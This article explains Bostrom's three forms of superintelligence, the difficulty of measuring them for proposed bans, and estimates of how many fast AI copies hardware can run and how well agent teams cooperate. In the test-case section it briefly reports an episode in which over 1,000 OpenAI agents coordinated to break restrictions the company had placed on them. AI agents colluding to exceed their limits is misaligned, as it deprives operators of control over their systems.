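# Speed, Collective and Quality Superintelligence: What a Ban Would Have to Cover

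## What are speed, collective and quality superintelligence?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that people care about, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). A chess program is not superintelligent, because it outperforms people only at chess.

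In chapter 3 of the book, Bostrom distinguishes three ways an intellect could meet that description. A speed superintelligence thinks as people do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many ordinary minds that together achieve what no existing organisation can. A quality superintelligence thinks better than people do. The distinction has mattered in practice since 2025, when campaigners and legislators began to draft bans on superintelligence, because a law written with one form in mind may miss the others.

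### Bostrom's three forms

A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", in Bostrom's words (quoted in Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018, *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*). His simplest example is a whole brain emulation running on fast hardware. Such an emulation is a computer simulation of a person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. In the passage, which *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces, an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are about right, since five hours at 10,000 times human speed equals 5.7 years of work without sleep, and eight hours at a million times equals a little over 900 years.

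To such a mind the outside world would seem almost frozen. Bostrom imagined a friend dropping a teacup, which the emulation watches fall for several hours while it orders a replacement, reads a couple of scientific papers and takes a nap. (At 10,000 times speed the fall would seem to last about 75 minutes, since a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre.) The speed-up gives the emulated person more time, much of it spent waiting for other people, but does not make her cleverer.

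The case for expecting such speeds rests on hardware. Bostrom put the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 firings a second and that of a microprocessor at about two billion cycles a second, a gap of seven orders of magnitude. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues more cautiously that even if a computer needed 1,000 steps in a row to capture the effect of one neural spike, hardware that existed in 2025 could still run human-style thoughts 10,000 times faster. That argument is about how quickly one step can follow another, but Trazzi and Yampolskiy point out that clock speed alone does not determine a processor's performance and that the brain does vastly more in parallel than a modern chip, so reaching such speeds would also take a great deal of hardware.

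A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general fields. Companies, governments and academic fields are also collectives, and they already outperform individuals. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists some of the ways. For example, trivia teams adopt the answer the group finds most credible, and markets combine what many separate people know. Bostrom did not count today's organisations as superintelligent, because a superintelligence must vastly outperform every existing cognitive system, including those organisations. As an example of what might qualify, he described MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion has the gifts of a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 such people would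 be alive there at once.

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes on the chapter for an online reading group, summarises Bostrom's view that a collective improves when it gains members or organises them better, and that it does best on work people can split up and do in parallel. The notes add that a person who thinks and acts ten times faster than normal finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. Organisations are also slow compared with the people in them. If somebody steals chewing gum from Target, the American shop chain, an employee reacts at the pace of one person. The company's collective intelligence contributed only through procedures and incentives designed months or years earlier.

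Quality superintelligence is a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom illustrates this with the gap between people and other animals. Nobody expects a larger or faster-thinking troop of chimpanzees to arrive at algebra. He found a similar gap among humans. Some people with otherwise normal abilities cannot recognise a simple tune, which suggests that certain talents depend on dedicated brain circuits. A machine might have talents of this kind that humans lack. He also speculated that philosophy's oldest problems remain unsolved because the human cortex is badly suited to them.

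People also differ from chimpanzees in having language and a vast inheritance of other people's discoveries, so some of the human advantage may be collective. Bostrom replied that isolated hunter-gatherer bands show great skill without belonging to any large society, but he conceded that this evidence is hard to interpret because such bands still learn from many earlier generations.

He also thought each form could eventually build the other two. The forms therefore differ in direct reach (what a system can do itself) but share indirect reach (what it can do by first building something else).

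### Models, copies and computing power

Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the systems today's campaigners have in mind are AI models. A model is stored as a large file of numbers. Training is the long computation that sets those numbers, usually by having the model predict enormous amounts of text and then practise tasks. Inference is running the finished model to produce an answer. A company trains a model once and can then run it as often as its hardware allows.

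Each running instance of a system is a copy, and the ability to be copied is the biggest difference between a machine and a skilled employee. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, stresses that an operator can duplicate a program's memory as exactly as its code. A new copy therefore starts with everything the original has learned, and an operator can stop and restart it at any time. An agent is a copy that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools such as a browser or a code editor. A population is a group of agents running at the same time, whether or not they cooperate. A human-level system, as used here, does most cognitive work about as well as a skilled professional, whatever its speed or number of copies.

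A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs those operations. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick for AI hardware, manages about 10^15 FLOP/s. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about 11.6 days, but in practice it would take longer, because chips don't reach full speed. A limit on FLOP restricts how much computation goes into making a model, while a limit on FLOP/s restricts how much hardware somebody may run, for training or for inference.

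### The proposed bans, and what they would have to measure

A ban on superintelligence is a law or treaty that forbids developing such a system, and usually operating one as well. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that development can be safe and the public strongly supports it. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, records that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, joined the call. Legislators in two countries followed in September 2026.

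The British MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the non-profit ControlAI drafted. It defines the systems it targets by their power to override the armed forces, government and police. Bills of this type very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers would not support this one. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Washington. It uses human ability as one of its measures and carries prison terms of up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

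Any such law needs a ceiling, the legal limit above which nobody may build or run an AI system, and it must be something an inspector can measure. Bostrom's definitions use terms such as "much faster" and "vastly" but give no numbers. Those terms are enough to tell the three forms apart, but a court would need to know how much faster. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's wider argument, objects that he never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify. The objection does limited damage to his three-way distinction, but it matters much more to a legislator who wants to base an offence on it.

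Speed is, in principle, the easiest of the three to measure. An inspector can give the same task to a machine and a skilled person and compare their times. The result will vary by task, since a system that drafts a contract a hundred times faster than a lawyer still has to wait just as long as a person would for a cell culture to grow.

The hard part of counting copies is deciding which ones belong together. One company's copies may be serving millions of unrelated customers, while a few agents from different companies may be working as a team. An inspector cannot distinguish these cases from the number of copies alone.

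Quality has no natural unit. *Superintelligence 5* notes that it is not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a given factor, partly because a mind can improve in several ways. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raises the same difficulty for regulators, who would have to decide when improvement across a broad enough range becomes unacceptable, since computers have beaten people at specialised tasks for decades.

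Genewein and colleagues come closer to a single scale. They borrow the idea of the Legg-Hutter score, which rates an agent by its average performance over every task a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. But they use it only as a guide to intuition. Their working standard is a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and that finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Fixing the year is sensible, because human performance otherwise rises as people get better tools. But regulators can't use this standard as a test, because they can't assemble the experts.

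Their standard also combines Bostrom's three forms. It requires both better results and greater speed, and it allows one superintelligence to consist of millions of instances, expressly to avoid separating individuals from collectives. That is a reasonable simplification for a report about where AI research might lead, but it won't work for a ceiling, because the drafter has to say whether the limit applies to one copy, to everything one company runs, or to a group of agents that nobody owns as a whole.

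### Three test cases

Three imagined systems show how far these measurements can come apart. A real system would probably mix their features.

Case A is a million copies of a human-level system, each running at 20 times human speed, that do not communicate. Each copy does a year's work in about 18 days. If they run day and night, together they do about 55,000 years of work a day. *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* estimates that all the world's AI researchers together do nearly 200 years of work a day, and all its mathematicians just over 400. Yet a competent professional with enough time could produce anything a copy produces, and because the copies do not communicate, thousands may be solving the same problem.

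It is unclear whether case A counts as superintelligence of any kind. Its twentyfold speed-up is smaller than that of Bostrom's emulations, but exceeds the tenfold speed-up that Genewein and colleagues mention. Its many copies form a collective only if somebody hands out the work and combines the results. Genewein and colleagues allow that a system that only matches experts across a broad range of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, though below the bar they set. An inspector who tested a single copy would find the work of a capable professional, done very quickly.

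In Case B, 10,000 agents run by several operators work on one project, and no agent is better than a human professional. The agents divide up the labour and pass results to one another. A fairly large company has that many employees, so size alone would not make the group superhuman. Whether it outperforms every existing organisation depends on how well the agents coordinate.

Part of this has already happened on a smaller scale. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites an episode that came to light in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the restrictions the company had placed on them. OpenAI could in principle have counted all of those agents, whereas in case B each operator sees only its own share, and every share may be lawful.

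Case C is one system, running at human speed, that solves problems no human team can. Measuring its speed or counting systems would reveal nothing unusual, and its hardware might be ordinary too. Trazzi and Yampolskiy, who recommend restricting an AI's hardware to keep it safe, accept that a system held to human speed in this way could still be qualitatively superintelligent. An inspector could identify it only by its results, and would have to recognise a correct answer to a question that no person could have answered. In mathematics that may be manageable, because a computer can check a formal proof that nobody would have found. For a diplomatic strategy or a plan to restructure an economy, the inspector might have to wait years to learn whether the answer was good.

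## How many fast copies can a given amount of hardware run?

A company that has just trained a model already has the hardware to run a great many copies of it. It can load the model's weights onto all its chips, and each group of chips can run hundreds of copies at once from one shared set of weights. Each copy needs separate memory only for what it has read and written so far.

Training a model also takes far more computation than running it. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) estimated that a large OpenAI training run in 2024 would have occupied 100,000 H100s for about four months. Under the assumptions below, the same chips could then run ten million copies at the speed of human thought.

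Language models write in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word, and each token takes a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic. A copy that works at ten times human speed writes ten times as many tokens per second, so it uses as much hardware as ten copies at human speed.

One copy at human pace needs the FLOP per token times the number of tokens a person thinks each second. To find what a whole fleet needs, multiply that by the number of copies and by how many times faster than a person each one runs. If the fleet uses all the hardware available, then:

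copies × speed multiple = usable FLOP/s ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second at human pace)

The hardware, the model and the human yardstick determine the right-hand side. The operator chooses how to divide the total between number and speed.

### One chip, worked through

For a single H100, the calculation needs four assumptions:

- The chip performs 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak.
- About 10% of that does useful work. Dean uses the same share for OpenAI's public services in 2024.
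- The model uses 50 billion parameters for each token, at 2 FLOP each (one multiplication and one addition). Parameters are the numbers in the model's file, and many large models use only a fraction of them at a time.
- A person thinks at 10 tokens per second.

The chip then has 10^14 usable FLOP/s and each token takes 10^11 FLOP, so it generates 1,000 tokens per second. That is enough for 100 copies at human pace, or 10 copies at ten times human pace.

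Only the first of these assumptions is firm. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, puts the usable share at 5% to 30% and gives a guess of 50 to 300 billion active parameters for GPT-5. It assumes that people think at 380 words a minute, or about 8.3 tokens per second, whereas Dean uses about ten words per second, or about 13 tokens. An operator can also store the model's numbers in a coarser 8-bit format, which roughly doubles the chip's FLOP/s.

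| Change to one assumption | Human-pace copies per H100 |
|---|---|
| No change | 100 |
| 5% of capacity usable | 50 |
| 30% of capacity usable | 300 |
| 300 billion active parameters | 17 |
| Human pace of 8.3 tokens per second | 120 |
| Human pace of 13 tokens per second | 77 |
| 8-bit numbers, 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 200 |

If all the unfavourable values hold at once, the chip runs about six copies. If all the favourable ones do, it runs about 720.

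A larger uncertainty is whether a machine's token does as much work as a token of human thought. Epoch AI drew on tests by METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, while a person thinking at 10 tokens per second uses 36,000. By that measure, the chip's 100 copies do the work of between 4 and 36 people. Milkweed's *Compute as People* gives a lower figure. It estimates that an H100 does about an hour of expert labour in half an hour, so one chip equals two workers. Both comparisons cover only tasks that models can already do. On some tasks, such as translation, Epoch AI notes that the machine needs fewer tokens than a person.

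An older method divides the available FLOP/s by an estimate of what the human brain performs, often 10^15. By this method, the usable part of an H100 equals a tenth of a person. The token method gives a thousand times more because it assumes that a model with 50 billion active parameters can do the job. The token method seems the better starting point for work that current models do well, but neither method shows how many workers a chip could replace in work they can't do.

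### Why the trade is not free

On real hardware, an operator can swap copies for speed at the constant rate in this relation only within a certain range. This is mainly because chips do arithmetic faster than they can fetch the numbers they need.

A model writes its tokens one at a time because each depends on those before it. For every token, the chip has to read the active parameters from memory, at a speed limited by its memory bandwidth. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) considers a small model, with 7 billion parameters, on Nvidia's older A100 chip. The model takes up 14 GB and the chip reads about 2 TB per second, so each pass takes about 7 milliseconds and a single user gets at most about 145 tokens per second. If the chip served that user at only 10 tokens per second, its arithmetic units would be idle more than 90% of the time.

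Operators use up the idle time by batching, or running many copies in step so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them. Up to a point, extra copies add little to the running time. *SLIM* (2026), which compares batches of 1 to 512 requests on four small models, describes total output as rising almost in proportion to batch size at first and then levelling off, while the time each request takes keeps growing.

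The same limits apply to the one-chip example. At one byte per parameter, 50 billion parameters take up 50 GB. An H100 reads about 3.6 TB per second, so it can read all the parameters about 72 times per second, which limits each copy to about 72 tokens per second. Running ten copies at 100 tokens per second therefore requires another technique. Storing each parameter in half a byte would be enough in principle. Speculative decoding is another option, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that this can triple the rate at which a system writes tokens.

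A hundred slow copies are limited instead by the size of the memory. An H100 has about 90 GB, so the parameters leave 40 GB for records of the copies' work. If these records are as compact as those of Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model whose design is public, each copy has room for about 11,000 tokens, the length of a long magazine article. An agent working on a large body of code may need ten times that, which would cut the number of copies to about ten. A model with many inactive parameters wouldn't fit on one chip, so in practice operators pool the memory of many chips.

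Epoch AI modelled such a pool, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, and its formula shows where the constant rate of exchange begins. These are idealised figures, before any allowance for real-world losses:

| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for the whole rack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,140 | about 11,000 |
| 869 | about 770 | about 670,000 |
| 1,738 | about 380 | about 670,000 |

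Above 869 users, doubling the number of users halves the speed. Below that number, serving fewer users adds little speed and greatly reduces output. Going from 869 users to 10 makes each stream about 50% faster but cuts the rack's output by 98%. The turning point also depends on how much the copies have to read, and it falls to about 130 users when requests are 25,000 tokens instead of 8,000.

Splitting one stream across more chips has limited benefit because the chips have to exchange results many times per token, and each exchange takes a minimum time however little data it carries. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates this for a model on 16 chips. Reading the parameters takes 0.6 milliseconds, but the 122 exchanges take 4 milliseconds, so a single stream can reach at most about 205 tokens per second. More chips of the same kind would not raise that limit. Epoch AI reached a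 similar figure by fitting its model to measured performance, which required a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per step.

Dean's forecast for 2027 shows the same trade-off. He calculates that 1,000 hypothetical inference chips running a model of 10 trillion parameters could support 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The second option is 30 times faster per copy but produces about a fifteenth as many tokens in total. Customers already pay more for speed. In February 2026 the programmer Simon Willison reported on his blog that Anthropic was offering a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times faster at six times the price. Some of the price difference may be profit, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of the extra speed.

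### How fast and how many in 2026

Epoch AI's spot checks in spring 2026 found that the large models most people use write about 30 to 60 tokens per second, three to six times the human pace assumed here. Specialised hardware is much faster. Cerebras builds a single chip from an entire silicon wafer, with fast memory on the chip. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) gives the company's speed figure for one of OpenAI's strongest models that summer. *Cerebras Systems Unveils Groundbreaking AI Performance Benchmark* (Miller, 2026) cites a speed result from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for Kimi K2.6 on the same hardware. Artificial Analysis also tested Groq 3 LPX, a new Nvidia system that plans every movement of data between chips before the work begins.

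| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Multiple of human pace | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | up to 750 | 75 | Er, vendor's figure |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 98 | Miller, citing Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras | over 1,200 | 120 | Willison, quoting OpenAI |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 343 | Nvidia, test by Artificial Analysis |
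| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip | 17,000 | 1,700 | Willison, vendor's figure |

Smaller models run fastest. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, reached 17,000 tokens per second by building a chip around one 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, which is far below human level. Strong models were available at 75 to 100 times the speed of human thought in 2026, but Bostrom's emulation at 10,000 times human speed would need 100,000 tokens per second. Speed also depends heavily on who runs the model. A Business Wire press release from May 2025 lists speeds for Llama 4 Maverick from 54 tokens per second on Microsoft's service to 2,522 on Cerebras. An inspector who timed the model on one provider's machines would learn little about how fast it could run on another's.

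Estimates of how many workers today's data centres could run vary widely, partly because they define a worker differently. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It divided OpenAI's output, about 19 trillion tokens a day, by the number of tokens a person processes in a working day. This gives 80 million workers if AI and human tokens are treated as equal, or between 2.4 and 24 million if the comparison is based on METR's software tasks. The 7 million estimate combines the two approaches. Epoch AI stresses that these workers could do only tasks AI can already do.

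*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), on a personal website, gives almost the same number, 6.8 million, but for the whole world. The match is a coincidence, because it counts one worker as 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 100 tokens per second, which is ten times the human pace used here.

A later estimate covers more of the world's hardware. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which provide roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, could generate between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6. That would be enough to run 50 million to 2 billion copies at human pace. The low end assumes requests of 128,000 tokens, which resemble long agent sessions, so it is probably the better guide to how many agents could work at once. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold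 a year.

On the one-chip assumptions, the million copies at 20 times human speed in case A would need 200,000 H100s. OpenAI alone already has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The 10,000 agents at human speed in case B would need only about 100 chips in total, so a legal limit on hardware would have to be lower than that to rule them out.

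### What speed does not buy

Most jobs involve some waiting, and a faster mind waits just as long. Amdahl's law, a rule that computer engineers use to predict the benefit of faster processors, describes the effect. If a share p of a task speeds up by a factor s and the rest takes as long as before, the task as a whole speeds up by:

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a job lasts 100 hours, with 90 spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for deliveries, test results or other people. If the thinking goes 100 times faster, it takes 54 minutes, but the waiting still takes 10 hours, so the whole job takes 10.9 hours, about nine times faster than before. Thinking 1,000 times faster saves less than another hour. Because of the waiting, faster thinking alone can't make this job more than ten times faster.

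Software has the same problem on a smaller scale. Nvidia says its new system writes a 5,000-token answer in about 1.5 seconds, compared with 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second. But if an agent then runs a one-minute test on each answer, the whole cycle drops only from 110 seconds to about 62, which is less than twice as fast.

People disagree about how much of the time taken by scientific and economic progress is spent waiting for slow processes. *Superintelligence 6*, from the reading group on Bostrom's book, cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who objects that faster thought would not speed up progress much because slower processes would soon hold it back. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, partly agrees in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He writes that cells and animals run at a fixed speed, that a major project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum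 duration, and that physicists short of data might not do drastically better if they were superintelligent.

He still expects that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of major biological discoveries tenfold or more, partly because some discoveries came long after they were possible. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a bacterial defence mechanism, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He also thinks many discoveries don't depend on one another, so different groups could pursue them at once.

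Amdahl's law assumes a fixed division between thinking and waiting, so it does not settle the argument. A fast researcher might redesign an experiment so that less of it has to run in sequence, or replace some of it with simulation. Amodei expects intelligence to work around such obstacles over time. That is plausible for some, but a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years cannot finish sooner.

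### Two descriptions that combine quality, number and speed

Few people who forecast advanced AI have a pure speed superintelligence in mind. Amodei's essay describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

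By this relation, a million copies at 10 times human pace would need roughly 100,000 H100s, the size of the 2024 training cluster in Dean's estimate. At 100 times human pace they would need roughly a million, and six times that if the model had 300 billion active parameters. The speed is partly a matter of definition. Amodei based his figure on systems that could write a page in about 20 seconds, which is far faster than a person writes but only about three or four times faster than a person thinks. A drafter who wrote "100 times human speed" into a law would have to specify which human activity it referred to.

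The other description is narrower and easier to test. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, another supplement to AI 2027, defined a "superhuman coder" as a system that would let an AI company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The definition covers writing the code for experiments but not deciding which experiments to run. It requires superhuman speed and many copies, but no agent has to write better code than the best human.

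To have a superhuman coder, a company with 1,000 research engineers would need to run 30,000 agents, each doing the work of 30 people, which is equivalent to 900,000 workers. At 100 workers per H100, that takes 9,000 chips, far fewer than the roughly 85,000 that make up 5% of OpenAI's stock. At 4 workers per chip, the low end of the estimate from METR's tasks, it takes about 225,000 chips, which exceeds that 5%. So whether the hardware for a superhuman coder already exists depends mostly on how many tokens such a system would need to do an hour of human work.

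Lifland and Jurkovic's 30-fold speed-up applies to finished tasks, and they say the agents need not think 30 times faster. An agent could qualify at a lower speed if it solved a problem in fewer steps than the engineer. To qualify using the same steps, an agent could spend at most a thirtieth of the engineer's total time waiting for tests, training runs and colleagues, however fast it thought.

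## When does a population of agents outperform its members?

A company that runs a million copies of a model can serve more customers than it could with one copy, but no customer gets a better answer. The total output is the sum of separate pieces of work, as in case A. Agents can achieve more on a task together than any of them could alone only if they divide it up, share what they find or correct each other's mistakes.

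Under the formal test in *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a group shows collective intelligence if its result is better than the best result any member achieves alone. Agents that never read each other's work are equivalent to the same number of separate agents, however capable each one is.

Separate attempts can still help when the answer is easy to check. If each copy has a 5% chance of solving a problem and the copies fail independently, the chance that at least one of 100 copies solves it is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. But copies of one model often fail together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. Running more copies also doesn't help if none of them has any chance of solving the problem.

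Tasks divide well when the parts don't depend on one another and the results are easy to check and combine, as when agents search 50 company reports for the same fact. A long proof is much harder to divide because each step builds on the previous one, so most of the agents would be waiting. Amdahl's law limits the gain from extra agents just as it limits the gain from faster ones.

### Teams against single agents

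Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search, typically starts three to five subagents in parallel, and combines their findings. Each subagent has its own context, the text a model can take into account at once, so the team can read much more than one agent could. On the company's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found them by splitting up the list, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

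The team also used more tokens. Anthropic's agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. In an analysis of scores on a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% gain therefore reflects both teamwork and greater token use. These effects are hard to separate because one agent with a limited context can't make good use of unlimited tokens.

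Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested what happens when the budget stays the same. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- **Independent** agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without checking them.
- **Centralised** teams had a coordinator that handed out work and reviewed it.
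- **Decentralised** teams debated as equals.
- **Hybrid** teams had a coordinator and could also message each other.

| Tasks | One agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised | about 55%, independent |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised | about 21%, independent |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised | about 56%, independent |
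| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | 27.8%, centralised |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | 44.4%, independent |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | 17.0%, independent |

A centralised team of agents outperformed a single agent by 80.8% in financial analysis, while a team of independent agents did 70% worse than a single agent in Minecraft. The average effect across all tasks and teams was −0.3%, or practically nothing.

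The records of individual runs show why the results differ so much. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, and the coordinator could then combine their reports. In Minecraft, a single agent needed three steps to make a wall: look up the recipe, move the materials and craft the object. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although the recipe took one step to find and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between agents used up tokens they needed for the task.

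Teams also tended to do worse than one agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, which was the paper's most robust statistical result. The software results are less certain because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 tasks, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, had summarised an earlier round of 180 configurations. The later version has 260 because it added two software benchmarks, which showed at best a marginal gain.

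The equal token budgets make the comparison fair but limit what it shows. Systems used an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, a small fraction of what GPT-5 typically uses on a software task that takes a person an hour. A team of four that shares 4,800 tokens has little room to think, let alone exchange messages. The results are good evidence that splitting a small budget is often wasteful, but weaker evidence about teams that work for days.

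Communication also grows quickly with team size. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of turns a team takes grows roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.72, so doubling the team multiplies the turns by about 3.3. A team of ten would need about 157 turns, compared with seven for one agent. The study tested teams of up to nine, so the curve can't reliably be extended to thousands of agents, but it suggests that a population that large couldn't work by having every agent talk to every other.

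### Larger groups in 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic published tests of larger groups. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and could choose where to look. A comparison group of agents worked separately on parts of the code that the researchers assigned.

With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Roughly half of the 266 were outside the code that the separate agents had to search. Excluding those, the coordinating agents found about five flaws per million tokens and the separate agents about three, which Anthropic treats as comparable. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The coordinating agents built their own tools and began to specialise, and Anthropic expects this to give groups a clear advantage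 in future, though the experiment had not yet shown one.

A search for flaws is easy to divide among agents, because a flaw that one agent misses doesn't spoil another's work. To test a project whose parts depend more on each other, the researchers had groups of 10 to 80 agents each build a fantasy game in 12 hours. The games were poor whether the agents organised themselves, had fixed roles or took orders from an agent acting as chief executive.

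The models differed in how well they combined their work. In groups of 80, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but left most of them unmerged, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, was the only one whose agents shared files and still merged most of their changes. This suggests progress in cooperation, but it did not make the games better.

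Another test measured whether a group can use knowledge that only one member has. Four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were spread among individual members. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the agents settled on the option their shared facts favoured. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so for most of these models it did better than a group with the same facts divided among its members.

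The best model's lead suggests that group skill can improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many multi-agent systems rely on elaborate written instructions and predicts that developers will train models to cooperate instead. If that prediction is right, the results from 2025 probably understate what later groups can do.

### The parallel-research exponent

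Economists who study growth have a similar problem with human researchers, since twice as many scientists do not make twice as many discoveries. They describe the relation with an exponent, usually written λ (lambda):

research output = constant × N^λ

Here N is the number of researchers. An exponent of 1 means that each additional researcher adds as much as the last. At 0.5, output grows as the square root of N, so 10,000 copies produce 100 times as much as one.

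| Exponent | Output of 100 copies | Output of 10,000 copies | Output of a million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 10 | 32 |

The discount applies to human organisations as well. If the exponent is 0.5, a field with 10,000 human researchers also does the work of 100, so the 10,000 human-level agents in case B would roughly match that field. To do ten times as much, they would need to number a million at an exponent of 0.5, or about 215,000 at 0.75. Adding agents can therefore produce a collective that far outperforms existing ones, but the number of agents has to grow much faster than the output.

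The exponent also affects how an operator should use its hardware. Within limits, the same chips can run 10,000 copies at human speed or 1,000 copies at ten times that speed. With an exponent of 0.5, the slower copies do the work of 100 researchers, while the faster ones do the work of about 316 (about 32 researchers working ten times as fast). Running fewer, faster copies is better until waiting for experiments or the extra computing power needed for higher speed cancels the gain.

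Economists have no settled value for the exponent. They often set it to 1 for simplicity and try lower values, such as 0.75 or 0.5, to allow for duplicated work. These are mostly modelling assumptions. The difficulty is clear from a standard equation for the growth of knowledge, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

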